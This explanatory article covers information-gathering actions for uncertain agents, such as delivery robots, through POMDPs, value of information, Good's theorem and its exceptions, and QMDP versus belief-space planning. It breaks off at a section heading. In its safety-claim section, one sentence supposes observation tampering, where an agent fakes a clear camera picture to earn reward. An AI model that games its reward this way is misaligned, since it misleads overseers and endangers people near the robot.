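# Information-gathering actions as a safety behavior for uncertain autonomous agents

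## What is an information-gathering action, and how could it make an agent safer?

An information-gathering action is one that an agent chooses at least partly because its result will improve a later decision. Examples include ordering a blood test before writing a prescription and checking a map before making a turn. The agent may be a person, a robot or a computer program, as long as it has to act without being sure what situation it is in.

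A delivery robot reaches a street crossing with mud smeared over its front camera. The mud blurs half of the picture and may be hiding a car. The robot can drive on as if the picture were sound, or stop and stay where it is. It can also first try to learn more about the road by taking more pictures, wiping the lens, turning so that a clean camera faces the traffic, creeping forward a little, or calling an operator. The muddy picture is a *degraded input*, an observation so noisy, incomplete, stale, corrupted or ambiguous that acting on it as if it were sound is risky.

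Real delivery robots already do some of this. According to Starship's help page, *What can we help you with?*, the company's grocery and takeaway robots take time to check for traffic at roads, and "If in doubt, the robot will not cross." A robot in difficulty alerts Starship's operations team, and a remote assistant helps it. Some robots also stop without anyone having planned it. Fortune (2025) reported that a Serve Robotics robot froze on a Los Angeles sidewalk in front of a pet baby goat, which its training data had not prepared it for. Freezing avoids hitting the goat, but it does not by itself help the robot work out what is in front of it.

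### What counts as gathering information

Whether an action counts as information-gathering depends on why the system chose it. *Active Visual Perception* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025), a review of machines that control what their own cameras see, applies two tests. The system must select the action partly for its expected effect on later visual evidence, and the resulting observation must inform a later estimate, plan or action. A robot on its rounds fails the first test if its new images are only a by-product of moving. A camera on a preset path also fails, however many views it collects, but the same path would pass if the system chose it to see behind an obstacle. Both tests also apply to systems without cameras. A program that opens a log file because its last command may have failed is gathering information in this sense, but one that reads the log every hour on a schedule is not.

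Nobody can sort actions into informative and uninformative ones just by looking at the movements. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998), which brought methods from operations research into AI planning, draws no such distinction because, in general, every action both changes the world and provides information. For example, a robot that stops to ask a question is also delayed, and one that drives forward may learn that the corridor is a dead end by crashing.

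*On Distinguishing Epistemic from Pragmatic Action* (Kirsh and Maglio, 1994) classifies actions as epistemic or pragmatic by their main function. Kirsh and Maglio studied people playing Tetris, the video game in which the player fits falling shapes into rows, and found many moves that brought a shape no nearer to its place. For example, a player may push a piece to the left and then back again. The board is unchanged, but the player may have learned something worth more than the lost time. Kirsh and Maglio call such moves epistemic actions. Their category is somewhat wider than the one used here because it includes actions that only save memory or mental effort, such as leaving a key in a shoe as a reminder. But the Tetris study shows that an ordinary move, with no special sensor involved, can be worth making for what it reveals.

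### Four kinds

The *observation channel* is everything between the state of the world and what the agent receives, such as sensors, logs, tool outputs, and people's answers. Information-gathering actions differ in what they do with this channel.

**Looking again** means taking another observation through the same channel. For example, the robot records ten more frames, or a program rereads a file. This helps with noise that varies between readings, but does very little about mud on the lens, which is in the same place in every frame.

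**Repositioning** changes the sensing channel itself, for example by changing the viewpoint, distance, exposure or choice of sensor, or by wiping the lens. The gain in information can be large. *State-Dependent Observation Noise Reintroduces Epistemic Value in Linear-Gaussian Active Inference* (Corva, 2026) gives an example in which a sensor's noise grows with distance from position 0, with variance $1 + x^2$ at position $x$. Starting from the same uncertainty, an agent can expect about 0.55 nats of information from its next reading at position 0, but only about 0.17 at position 2 (a nat is about 1.4 bits). The paper's everyday examples are walking closer to read a sign and switching on a light before searching a room.

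**Probing** is running a small test on the world to learn from the result. A robot arm nudges a box to expose its hidden side. A program runs a command on one copied file before running it on a thousand originals. The delivery robot is probing when it creeps forward to find out whether an oncoming cyclist slows down, but repositioning when it makes the same movement to see past a parked van. Because a probe works by changing something, it can do damage that another look from the same spot would not.

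**Asking** gets the answer from a person or another trusted system. The answer can cover things that no sensor can detect, such as which of two doors the customer meant. But asking takes someone's time, so it is practical only if it is rare. According to *A delivery robot completes 99.2 percent of its route alone* (Rojas, 2026), the Baemin delivery robots in Seoul now cover 99.2 percent of their distance without human help, and one operator can supervise more than 20 of them, up from two or three at the start.

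### Stopping, abstaining and falling back

An agent in doubt can also abstain (decline the task or question), stop, or fall back to a default such as returning to the depot. These cautious options limit harm, but the agent learns nothing from them. A robot that stops at the kerb with mud on its lens faces the same decision a minute later, with the same blurred picture.

A robot standing still keeps receiving images. It is looking again if a later decision depends on those images, for example if a clear view would make it start moving. Otherwise, it has simply stopped. The Starship rule includes both: the robot first takes time to assess the road, and if doubt remains, it does not cross. In practice the two often go together, because a pause gives the robot time to look.

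Calls to an operator can be divided in the same way. If the operator takes the controls and steers the robot across the road, the robot has handed over the decision, which is a fallback with a person as the default. If the operator replies that the road is clear and the robot uses the reply in deciding to cross, it has gathered information. The difference matters a good deal for judging an agent, because the agent's use of an answer affects the outcome only in the second case.

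Stopping isn't always the safe choice either. It usually is at the kerb, but halfway across the road it may be the most dangerous thing the robot could do.

### Belief states and Bayes' rule

The *state* is everything about the world that matters to the decision, such as where the cars are. An *observation* is what the agent receives, such as a picture. Since the agent cannot see the state directly, it keeps a *belief state*, which is a probability for each possible state.

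An agent that keeps only its most likely state can miss the need to gather information. Kaelbling and colleagues give the example of an office robot that is almost certain it is in the north-east corner of either the fourth or the seventh floor. If the robot stored only its best guess, say the fourth floor, it would have no record that it might be on the seventh, and so no reason to read a sign on the wall.

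Bayes' rule says how an observation should change a belief state. Multiply the old probability of each state by the probability of getting this observation if that state were the true one, then rescale the results so that they add up to one. The standard toy case, also from that paper, has an agent in front of two closed doors, with a tiger behind one and a reward behind the other. The agent can open a door or listen, and when it listens it hears the tiger on the correct side with probability 0.85. At first each side has probability 0.5. The agent listens and hears the tiger on the left:

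- tiger on the left: 0.5 × 0.85 = 0.425
- tiger on the right: 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.075

The two values add up to 0.5, so rescaling gives 0.425 / 0.5 = 0.85 for the left. Hearing the second sound from the left as well would raise this to about 0.97, while hearing it from the right would return it to 0.5.

In the paper, the agent's reward is 10 for opening the right door, −100 for meeting the tiger and −1 for each listen. If the agent starts with no idea where the tiger is and faces a long run of such choices, the best policy is to keep listening until it has heard the tiger twice more on one side than on the other. If listening is right only 65 percent of the time, the required lead grows to five. This extra listening follows from the probabilities and payoffs, without an explicit rule. They determine the *value of information*, the rise in expected utility from deciding after an observation instead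 of before it.

All of this assumes that the agent knows how accurate its hearing is. Suppose it assumes an accuracy of 0.85 but has gone deaf and registers left or right at random. Two "lefts" in a row will still raise its belief in "left" to 0.97, although the true probability is 0.5. Kaelbling and colleagues state that the belief state gives the true probabilities because the agent computes it from a correct model of the world and of its observations. Mud on a lens would make the model incorrect unless the model accounted for mud.

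### The POMDP

The usual formal model for acting under these conditions is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and the action, and not on how the world got there. In the version that Kaelbling and colleagues use, a POMDP has these parts:

- $S$, a set of states of the world
- $A$, a set of actions
- $T(s, a, s')$, the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$
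- $R(s, a)$, the reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$
- $\Omega$, a set of possible observations
- $O(s', a, o)$, the probability of observation $o$ when action $a$ has led to state $s'$

More recent definitions, such as the one in *Leveraging the Value of Information in POMDP Planning* (2026), add a starting belief, a discount factor for later rewards and, for problems of fixed length, a number of steps. The agent aims to maximize its expected reward over time, and its *policy* is a rule that assigns an action to each belief state.

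In this notation, the new belief after action $a$ and observation $o$ is

$$b'(s') = \frac{O(s', a, o)\,\sum_{s} T(s, a, s')\,b(s)}{\Pr(o \mid a, b)}$$

The sum gives the probability of each state after the action, the factor $O$ weights it by how likely the observation is in that state, and the denominator rescales the results to add up to one. Listening does not move the tiger, so the sum leaves the probabilities unchanged in that example. It does change them in another of the paper's examples, a row of four squares in which the third is the goal. An agent that is equally likely to be on any of the other three tries to go east, which works nine times in ten and otherwise takes it west. It does not see the goal, so its probabilities for squares one, two and four go from a third each to 0.10, 0.45 and 0.45. The agent has learned about its position from an ordinary move and from not seeing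 the goal.

A POMDP has no separate component for information-gathering actions. Listening is an action like opening a door, and only $O$ makes it informative. An agent that solves its POMDP will therefore listen exactly when listening leads to more expected reward.

### Where the idea came from

The earliest work on information-gathering actions comes from control theory, the engineering of systems that use feedback from measurements to steer something. Feldbaum (1960) introduced dual control in *Dual control theory. I*. As Corva explains it, a controller of an uncertain process must use the same signal both to direct the process towards the goal and to probe it, disturbing it a little to learn about it so that later control improves.

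Many controllers learn without probing. *Dual Control for Approximate Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2015) distinguishes adaptive control, which considers only past observations, from dual control, which also considers future ones. Too much focus on either learning or control makes the other worse. *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* (2021) describes finding the right mix of the two as the grand goal of its field.

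The exact solution to Feldbaum's problem is usually too hard to compute, so control theorists asked when probing is unnecessary. Yaakov Bar-Shalom and Edison Tse answered this for systems with linear dynamics and quadratic costs. If the controls can move the state but cannot change how accurately the controller can estimate it, the controller can treat its best estimate as the truth without any loss in performance. Gathering information helps only when the agent's actions affect what it will know.

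In decision theory, Ronald Howard's "Information Value Theory" (1966) analysed how much a decision-maker should be willing to pay to learn something before choosing. In computer vision, Bajcsy's *Active Perception* (1988) objected that most work on machine perception analysed passively sampled data, whereas people look actively, adjusting their pupils, turning their heads and putting on spectacles. *Agents in the Large* (2026) applies the same idea to AI agents that run for long periods. Such an agent has access to more information than it can process, so its current activity has to determine what it looks for, and what it needs to sense can change when the activity does.

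### The safety claim

The claim is that an agent that gathers information when it is unsure will do less harm than one that acts on what it already has, and will get more done than one that simply stops. In robotics, this is still more a goal than an achievement. *Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of robots that run on large AI models, describes the goal as a robot that gathers missing information, verifies each step and recognises when it must stop or raise an exception. The survey found no evidence of sustained, unattended operation at that level across a broad domain.

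The claim rests on three premises. Any of them can fail, and one failure may be enough to cancel the benefit.

The agent must be able to recognize when it is uncertain. The delivery robot will wipe its lens only if its software detects that the picture is bad. Li and colleagues warn that a model may produce a confident interpretation that the current observation does not adequately support. The deaf agent at the tiger's door is a simple example of this.

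The agent also has to be able to learn without doing harm or using too many resources. Creeping forward for a better view puts the robot in the road. If it asks an operator instead, the answer may take a minute, with traffic already moving. Li and colleagues note that a viewpoint that is good in theory may be unreachable, unsafe or too resource-intensive.

Finally, the agent has to use what it learns as its designers intended. A POMDP planner works with rewards attached to belief states, so, as Kaelbling and colleagues remark, the agent seems to earn reward merely for believing that it is in a good state. This is harmless in their model because the agent's beliefs come from a correct model of the world. But an agent that can interfere with its own observation channel may earn more reward by *observation tampering*, such as making the picture of the road look clear when the road is not.

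## When is information worth its cost?

An agent that knows it is uncertain, and can gather more information without doing harm, still has to decide whether doing so is worth the effort. Decision theory gives an exact answer if the agent has probabilities for the states of the world, utilities for the outcomes, and an estimate of how likely each observation is in each state.

*The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry* (Pettigrew, 2024) gives a small example. A person deciding whether to go out thinks sun, wind and rain are equally likely. Staying in is worth 8 whatever the weather. Going out is worth 14 in sun, 6 in wind and 1 in rain, which averages 7. Without more information, the person should stay in.

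Now suppose the person can look through a window before deciding. They would go out if it was sunny, for a value of 14, and otherwise stay in, for a value of 8. This plan averages 10, so looking is worth 10 − 8 = 2, and the person should look if doing so reduces the value of the outcome by less than 2.

In general, let $b(s)$ be the agent's probability for state $s$ and $U(a, s)$ the utility of action $a$ in that state. The value of perfect information, meaning an observation that reveals the state with certainty, is

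$$\text{VPI} = \sum_s b(s)\,\max_a U(a,s) \;-\; \max_a \sum_s b(s)\,U(a,s)$$

The first term is the agent's expected utility if it sees the state before choosing the best action, and the second is its expected utility if it decides now.

Most observations are imperfect. If observation $o$ has probability $\Pr(o)$ and changes the agent's belief to $b(s \mid o)$ by Bayes' rule, its value is

$$\text{VOI} = \sum_o \Pr(o)\,\max_a \sum_s b(s \mid o)\,U(a,s) \;-\; \max_a \sum_s b(s)\,U(a,s)$$

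The agent should make the observation if this value exceeds its cost. The value of perfect information is an upper limit on the value of any imperfect observation, and it is easier to calculate because it doesn't depend on a sensor's error rates. In the weather example, a forecast that costs 3 isn't worth buying, however accurate it is.

### Good's theorem

The statistician I. J. Good proved in "On the Principle of Total Evidence" (1967) that free information never lowers the expected utility of an agent that follows these rules. The proof takes a few lines. Let $a^*$ be the best action without the observation. After any observation $o$, the agent can still choose $a^*$, so its best choice is at least as good as that:

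$$\max_a \sum_s b(s \mid o)\,U(a,s) \;\ge\; \sum_s b(s \mid o)\,U(a^*,s)$$

We then average both sides over the possible observations, weighting each by $\Pr(o)$. The left side becomes the expected utility of looking first. On the right, the updated beliefs average to the original belief, because $\sum_o \Pr(o)\,b(s \mid o) = b(s)$, so that side becomes the expected utility of choosing $a^*$ now. Looking first is therefore at least as good as choosing now.

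Frank Ramsey and Janina Hosiasson both saw this before Good. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, points to an unpublished note by Ramsey and a neglected paper that Hosiasson published in 1931. According to Pettigrew, Hosiasson's version is more general. If two observations cost the same and one reveals everything the other does and more, the agent never expects to do worse with the fuller one.

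The theorem is about expected value, so true information can still lead to a worse outcome, even though the good cases outweigh the bad ones on average. If the person in the example learns only that it is not raining, going out has an expected value of 10, so the person goes. If it turns out to be windy, the person gets 6 but would have gotten 8 without the information.

### Learning a lot for no benefit

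The proof also shows that an observation has value only if some possible result would change the decision. If $a^*$ is still a best action after every possible result, the two sides are equal and the value is zero.

Information gain measures something else, and the weather example separates the two neatly. Suppose the person can ask one yes-or-no question. Each of the three obvious questions singles out one of three equally likely states, so each has the same expected information gain, but their values differ:

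| Question | Information gain | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Is it sunny? | 0.92 bits | 2 |
| Is it raining? | 0.92 bits | 1.33 |
| Is it windy? | 0.92 bits | 0 |

The first question is worth as much as seeing the weather outright, because sun is the only state in which going out is best. The third is worthless because the person stays in whatever the answer is. Even if it isn't windy, going out is worth (14 + 1) / 2 = 7.5, which is less than the 8 from staying in. An agent that chose its questions by information gain would have no reason to prefer one over another.

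Kaelbling and colleagues plot the best expected reward against the agent's belief. Each fixed plan gives a straight line, and the best reward at each belief is the highest of these lines, so the graph sags in the middle, where the agent is most uncertain, and rises towards the ends. An observation moves the agent's belief left or right along the graph. Because the graph sags, the best expected reward, averaged over the possible new beliefs, is at least as high as it was at the original belief. If the possible new beliefs all lie on one straight stretch of the graph, the agent gains nothing from the observation.

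These calculations use the agent's own probabilities, so an agent that is wrongly certain of something will assign zero value to checking it.

### The tiger by hand

A single round of the tiger problem, with no discounting of later rewards, is simple enough to work out by hand. The agent receives 10 for opening the safe door, −100 for opening the tiger's door, and −1 for each listen, which is 85 percent accurate.

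If the agent has no idea where the tiger is, opening a door at once has an expected reward of (10 − 100) / 2 = −45. After one listen, the agent opens the door on the quieter side and is right with probability 0.85. The expected reward is then 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5, or −7.5 after the 1-point penalty for listening. The first listen therefore raises the expected reward by 37.5.

The agent can also keep listening until one side leads by a fixed number of sounds. Each sound on one side multiplies the odds in its favour by 0.85 / 0.15, or about 5.7, and a sound on the other side cancels it. At a lead of $k$, the probability that the leading side is the true one is therefore

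$$q_k = \frac{0.85^k}{0.85^k + 0.15^k}$$

The average number of listens is the average final count towards the true side divided by the average change per listen. Each listen moves the count towards the true side by 0.85 − 0.15 = 0.7 on average. When the agent stops, the count is $k$ towards the true side with probability $q_k$ and $k$ towards the wrong side otherwise, so the final count averages $k(2q_k - 1)$ towards the true side. For a lead of two, the average number of listens is 2 × 0.94 / 0.7, or about 2.7.

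| Lead before opening | Chance of the safe door | Average listens | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0 | −45 |
| 1 | 85% | 1 | −7.5 |
| 2 | 97.0% | 2.7 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 99.5% | 4.2 | 5.2 |
| 4 | 99.9% | 5.7 | 4.2 |

The best lead is three. Waiting for a lead of four would reduce the expected loss by about 0.5, because the agent would be less likely to open the tiger's door, but it would take about 1.5 more listens. Over a long run of rounds the best lead is only two, because rewards there lose value with time and every extra listen delays them.

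The best amount of listening grows slowly as the stakes rise. If the penalty for meeting the tiger were 1,000 instead of 100, the best lead would increase from three sounds to four. As long as the errors in the sounds are independent, one more sound in the lead cuts the odds of error by a factor of 5.7, so a little more evidence offsets a much larger penalty.

Listening is not always an information-gathering action, even in this problem. Kaelbling and colleagues also consider an agent with one step left, which must either open a door or listen. It should listen unless it is at least 90 percent sure where the tiger is. The agent has no later decision in which to use what it hears, so listening is better only because it avoids the risk of opening the wrong door.

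### Why one look can seem worthless when several are not

So far the agent has had to open a door eventually. Suppose it can also walk away for a payoff of 0. Opening a door is then worthwhile only if the agent is more than 10/11, or about 91 percent, sure that the door is safe. One listen can make it at most 85 percent sure, so it will walk away whatever it hears. By the formula above, a single listen therefore has a value of zero and a cost of 1. An agent that compares "listen once, then decide" (−1) with "leave now" (0) will leave.

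That is a mistake. Suppose the agent listens exactly twice, opens a door if the sounds agree, and otherwise walks away. The sounds agree 74.5 percent of the time. When they do, the agent is 97 percent sure, and opening a door is worth about 6.7. The whole plan is therefore worth 0.745 × 6.7 − 2, or about 3, compared with the earlier figure of 5.2 for listening until one side leads by three.

People often call the one-step calculation *myopic* because it credits each observation only for the decisions that observation could change by itself. Two sounds that are useless separately can be decisive together, like two halves of a password, but the first gets no credit because the second hasn't arrived yet. An agent that reasons this way will look too little when the default is tolerable, the danger is large and each look reveals little. A delivery robot at the kerb with a smeared camera is a fairly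 good example.

A safe default, such as the option to leave, also lowers the value of gathering information, because the agent already has a way to avoid the harm. A listen yields about 0.39 bits of information whether or not the agent can leave. It is worth 38.5, before subtracting the penalty for listening, if the agent must open a door straight afterwards, but nothing by itself if the agent can leave instead.

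### Actions that cannot be undone

Listening is valuable in the tiger problem partly because opening the wrong door is final. If the wrong door instead carried a penalty of 2 and the agent could then open the other one, opening a door at random would give 10 half the time and 8 otherwise, an average of 9. Listening once first would give 0.85 × 10 + 0.15 × 8 − 1 = 8.7. When mistakes can be reversed at a small penalty, the agent does better by acting right away and learning from the result.

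Economists worked out the opposite case in the 1970s. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Claude Henry, in a separate paper the same year, studied developments that destroy a natural area, such as a forest or canyon, whose future worth is unknown. Arrow and Fisher call what the developer gives up *quasi-option value*.

*Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) sets out the model with two periods. The owner of a tract of land can develop it now or preserve it for now. Development is permanent, and by the start of the second period the owner will have learned what the land is worth in its natural state.

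Suppose developing the land now brings 10 in the first period and 50 in the second. Preserving it brings nothing in the first period and either 100 or 0 in the second, with equal probability. If the owner ignores the coming news, developing now seems better, because it is worth 60 and preserving for good is worth an expected 50. But an owner who waits for the news can preserve the land and get 100 if it proves valuable, or develop it then and get 50 if it doesn't. Waiting is therefore worth an expected 75, so the owner should wait.

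Fisher defines the option value as the gain from using the news, given that the land is still undeveloped:

$$E\big[\max(\text{develop},\ \text{preserve})\big] - \max\big(E[\text{develop}],\ E[\text{preserve}]\big)$$

This is 75 − 50 = 25 here, and it can never be negative, for the same reason as in Good's theorem. It is the value of information to an agent that has not yet acted. An owner who has already developed the land will hear the same news but can't use it. An irreversible action therefore makes later information worthless, a drawback that is easy to miss. This is true even without risk aversion, since the owner in the example cares only about the average.

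The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a manual on cost-benefit analysis, prefers a stricter measure, which is how much more waiting is worth than the better of the two immediate commitments. In the example, that would be 75 − 60 = 15. The chapter also says that delay has this benefit only when the future is uncertain, the action is irreversible, and waiting brings information that helps resolve the uncertainty.

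Waiting for more information can also do permanent damage. The OECD discusses climate policy, where money spent on cutting emissions may be impossible to recover, but warming that happens during the wait may also be impossible to reverse. An agent in this position has to compare the two losses. A robot that pauses halfway across a road to gather more images has the same problem over a few seconds.

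The size of the value in practice depends heavily on the case, and the evidence is thin. The OECD reports a study of tropical forests in Costa Rica in which quasi-option value justified some extra conservation but mattered much less than ordinary questions about what the forest was worth. By contrast, in a survey of only 158 people about improving the water in Clear Lake, Iowa, the compensation that respondents implicitly wanted for giving up a year of learning was more than 75 percent of what they would pay for the improvement. The theory is also cleanest for all-or-nothing choices. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, found that some of its conclusions need modifying when land can be developed by degrees.

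### Where Good's theorem fails

Gathering information usually takes time, energy or money, and keeps the agent from doing something else. If each listen at the tiger's door cost 5, an agent that could walk away should do so at once, because it would need at least two listens to justify opening a door, and those would cancel out the prize of 10. Pettigrew subtracts such costs, state by state if necessary. Waiting a minute for an operator's reply does little harm on an empty pavement but is dangerous on a level crossing.

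The traditional defence of the theorem, which Wheeler describes as a piece of Bayesian lore, is that every apparent exception involves a hidden cost of learning. Once that cost is counted, the agent faces an ordinary trade-off. This defence accounts very well for exceptions that involve delay or effort, but less well for the ones that follow, in which looking takes no time, effort or money.

#### Misreading the source

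The proof assumes that the agent updates correctly on the information it receives. Pettigrew gives an example in which every answer is true and asking still does harm. A handkerchief is rose, teal or ochre with equal probability. If it is rose or teal, its owner answers "rose or teal". If it is ochre, the owner answers "teal or ochre". The agent can then take a gamble that pays 3 if the handkerchief is teal and loses 2 otherwise.

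Before asking, the agent values the gamble at (3 − 2 − 2) / 3 = −1/3 and declines. If it takes the answer at face value, either answer raises the probability of teal to one half, so the gamble looks worth (3 − 2) / 2 = 0.5 and the agent accepts. Asking therefore guarantees that the agent takes a gamble it rightly considered bad before asking.

The agent can fix this by updating on the fact that the owner gave the answer, as well as on its content. The owner answers "teal or ochre" only when the handkerchief is ochre, so an agent that knows this will decline on hearing that answer and accept on hearing "rose or teal". The same answers are now worth +1/3. Pettigrew credits the general form of this fix to Miriam Schoenfield and notes a continuing dispute about whether an agent can always apply it. Applying it requires a correct model of the observation channel, including how a source chooses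 what to report.

#### Caution about risk

Good's agent maximizes expected utility. The philosopher Lara Buchak has defended a different theory, in which a rational agent may give extra weight to bad outcomes. The agent starts from the utility of the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, multiplied by a weight $r(p)$, where $p$ is the probability of doing at least that well. This is ordinary expected utility when $r(p) = p$, but the agent is cautious when, for example, $r(p) = p^2$.

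Suppose £0, £1 million and £5 million have utilities of 0, 1 and 2, and the cautious agent can choose between £1 million for certain and a random ticket in a lottery. Tickets 1 to 89 pay £1 million, ticket 90 pays nothing, and tickets 91 to 100 pay £5 million. The agent values the lottery at 0.99² + 0.10² = 0.9901 and the certain £1 million at 1, so it takes the certain £1 million.

Before choosing, the agent could find out for free whether the ticket's number is above 89. If it isn't, both options pay the same. If it is, the lottery pays £5 million with probability 10/11 and is worth (10/11)² × 2, or about 1.65, so the agent would choose it. Finding out therefore gives the agent the lottery's payoffs in every case. It values those at 0.9901, so it would give up a little utility to avoid finding out.

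Buchak (2010), in *Instrumental rationality, epistemic rationality, and evidence-gathering*, accepts that in some situations the risk of misleading evidence outweighs the gain from good evidence, and that a rational agent should then not look further. Campbell-Moore and Salow (2019) extend the argument from practical choices to beliefs. They argue that if this kind of risk-avoidance is rational, avoiding evidence can be commendable even when the goal is to have accurate beliefs. Others would conclude instead that an attitude is not rational if it makes an agent give something up to stay ignorant.

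#### Probabilities that are vague or unusual

An agent may also have no single probability for an event. Pettigrew discusses the best-known case, an urn from Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 paper, with 30 red balls and 60 that are yellow or black in an unknown proportion. Under one cautious rule, called Γ-maximin, the agent ranks each bet by its lowest expected value over the proportions the evidence allows.

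Bet 1 pays £1 million on red or yellow, so its chance of winning could be as low as one third. Bet 2 pays £1 million on yellow or black, and its chance of winning is exactly two thirds. The agent picks Bet 2. Now suppose the agent can learn for free whether the ball is yellow. If the ball is yellow, both bets win. If it is not, Bet 2 wins only on black, which might have probability zero, while Bet 1 wins on red, which has a probability of at least one third, so the agent would switch to Bet 1. Before it learns anything, the agent therefore sees learning as swapping a chance of two thirds for one that might be only one third, and it prefers not to learn.

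*Can Free Evidence Be Bad?* (Bradley and Steele, 2015) examines the conflict between valuing free evidence and allowing imprecise probabilities. The conflict matters for designing safe agents because weighting bad outcomes heavily and planning for the least favorable probability are both natural ways to make a machine cautious, and either can make it refuse free evidence.

One reply works for both the risk-averse agent and the imprecise one. If an agent chooses a plan before it looks and sticks to it afterwards, it can always choose a plan that ignores the result, so looking can't make things worse by the standards it had at the start. The drawback is that the agent must sometimes act against the preferences it has at the moment of choice. In the lottery example, it would have to take the certain million after learning that its ticket had ten chances in eleven of winning five million.

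A more technical exception arises with infinite sets of possibilities. Standard probability theory requires *countable additivity*, which means that the probabilities of an infinite list of mutually exclusive events must add up to the probability that one of them happens. Some statisticians require this only for finite lists. Joseph Kadane, Mark Schervish and Teddy Seidenfeld showed in "Is Ignorance Bliss?" (2008) that an agent whose probabilities are only finitely additive may pay to avoid free data.

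For example, suppose someone tosses a fair coin out of the agent's sight. On heads, a machine prints the whole number $n$ with probability $1/2^n$. On tails, it prints a number drawn evenly from all the whole numbers, so each has probability zero. Any number the agent sees had positive probability on heads and zero probability on tails, so the agent becomes certain of heads. Before looking, the agent values a bet that wins 1 on heads and loses 2 on tails at −0.5, but it knows it would accept the bet after seeing any number, so it does better by not looking.

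The exception can occur only if an observation has infinitely many possible values. A digital camera image or a text message of limited length has only finitely many, so the averaging step in Good's proof still holds.

#### When others react to what the agent knows

The proof also assumes that gathering information does not change the rest of the world. This assumption easily fails when other people are involved. Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, calls the theorem's general conclusion "clearly false" and examines the proof's presuppositions.

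Take a used car that is equally likely to be good or bad. A good one is worth 8 to the seller and 10 to the buyer, and a bad one is worth 2 to the seller and 4 to the buyer. If neither can tell which it is, the car is worth 5 on average to the seller and 7 to the buyer. They agree on a price of 6, and each gains 1.

If the seller can now inspect the car for free, and the buyer knows this, the seller will sell a good car only for 8 or more. But the buyer won't pay more than 7 for a car of unknown quality. Only bad cars are sold, at a price of about 3, so the free inspection lowers the seller's average gain to 0.5.

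If the seller inspects the car in secret, the buyer still offers 6. The seller keeps a good car and sells a bad one at a profit of 4, for an average gain of 2. The knowledge is therefore worth something, and the loss comes entirely from the buyer's reaction to knowing that the seller has looked. The standard reply is to count that reaction among the consequences of looking. This corrects the calculation, but it doesn't restore the rule that free information is always worth having. The agent now needs a model of what others will believe about it, as do an AI assistant and the person it works for when each acts on what the other seems to know.

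## Which planning methods make an agent look before it acts?

The value of an observation affects an agent's choices only if its planning method calculates that value. Two delivery robots can have the same muddy camera, beliefs and destination, but only one will wipe its lens, because only that robot's planner predicts how its beliefs will change.

### Planning as if the state were known

The simplest method is *certainty equivalence*. The agent treats its best estimate of the state as true and chooses the best action for that state. When a new observation arrives, it updates the estimate and plans again. The agent still learns from whatever it happens to see, but because it plans as if its estimate were certain, it has no reason to choose an action that would reduce its uncertainty. In *Belief space planning assuming maximum likelihood observations* (2010), Platt, Tedrake and colleagues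 call this a fundamental failing.

Littman, Cassandra and Kaelbling (1995), in *Learning Policies for Partially Observable Environments*, studied a less drastic shortcut called QMDP, which keeps the whole belief state but simplifies the future. It first solves the problem as if the agent could always see the state. This turns the POMDP into an ordinary Markov decision process, or MDP, which is far easier to solve. The solution gives the value $V_{\text{MDP}}(s)$ of being in each state, and from that the value of each action:

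$$Q_{\text{MDP}}(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s,a,s')\,V_{\text{MDP}}(s')$$

Here $\gamma$ is the discount factor for later rewards. The agent then averages these values over its belief and chooses

$$a = \arg\max_a \sum_s b(s)\,Q_{\text{MDP}}(s,a)$$

The average accounts for the agent's present uncertainty. But $V_{\text{MDP}}(s')$ is the value for an agent that can see $s'$, so QMDP plans as if all uncertainty will vanish after the next action, whichever action that is. Giving up reward to make an observation then looks wasteful, because the agent expects to know the state after any other action too.

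A QMDP agent may still look before it acts, as Hauskrecht points out in a 2000 survey of approximate methods. In the single-round tiger problem, for example, opening a door is initially worth −45. QMDP values listening at −1 + 10 = 9 because it assumes that the agent will know where the tiger is one step later. The agent therefore keeps listening until opening a door seems worth more than 9. That takes a lead of three sounds for one door over the other, which happens to be the best lead to wait for.

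Suppose the agent can also wait, at a penalty of 0.5, without hearing anything. QMDP values waiting at 9.5, so the agent waits. Its belief doesn't change, so it keeps waiting forever. In the original problem, it listened only because listening postponed the decision.

QMDP is attractive because it needs little computation. According to *Learning Policies for Partially Observable Environments*, existing techniques could not find satisfactory policies for problems with more than a dozen states. One QMDP update takes on the order of $|A||S|^2$ operations, where $|A|$ and $|S|$ are the numbers of actions and states. With six actions and 20 states, that is about 2,400 operations.

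### Planning over belief states

The full solution treats the agent's belief as the thing that its actions change. For each action, the planner lists the possible observations, uses Bayes' rule to work out the belief that each would produce, and asks how well the agent could do from there. Araya-López, Buffet and colleagues (2010), in *A POMDP Extension with Belief-dependent Rewards*, give the standard equation for the value of a belief with $n$ steps left:

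$$V_n(b) = \max_a \Big[\sum_s b(s)\,R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_o \Pr(o \mid a,b)\,V_{n-1}(b^{a,o})\Big]$$

The belief after action $a$ and observation $o$ is $b^{a,o}$, and $V_0$ is zero. The planner calculates the values with one step left, then uses them to calculate the values with two steps left, and so on.

In the tiger problem, this planner listens instead of getting stuck waiting, because it counts only the information each action would actually provide. Waiting leaves the belief at 50–50, so waiting and then opening a door is worth −45.5, compared with −7.5 for listening first.

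The drawback is the computation required. Hauskrecht's test problem is a maze of 20 rooms with six actions and eight observations. The robot moves in an unintended direction 30 percent of the time, and it can use a step to check for walls with an imperfect sensor. A planner that considered every action and observation would have up to 48 branches after one step and about 255 million after five. Exact methods avoid much of this work, but the ones Hauskrecht tried still could not solve the maze. Platt and colleagues cite a proof that planning in a POMDP is *PSPACE-complete*, even for a fixed number of steps, which means it is at least as hard as any problem that can be solved with memory that grows polynomially with the problem's size.

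Practical planners therefore approximate. Point-based methods update the plan only at selected beliefs, such as those the agent could reach from its starting point. Araya-López and colleagues credit these methods with much of the recent progress in solving POMDPs. Planners can also work out one step ahead in full and use the QMDP values after that. In Hauskrecht's maze, this generally collected more reward than QMDP alone but took longer to choose each action.

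### The light-dark problem

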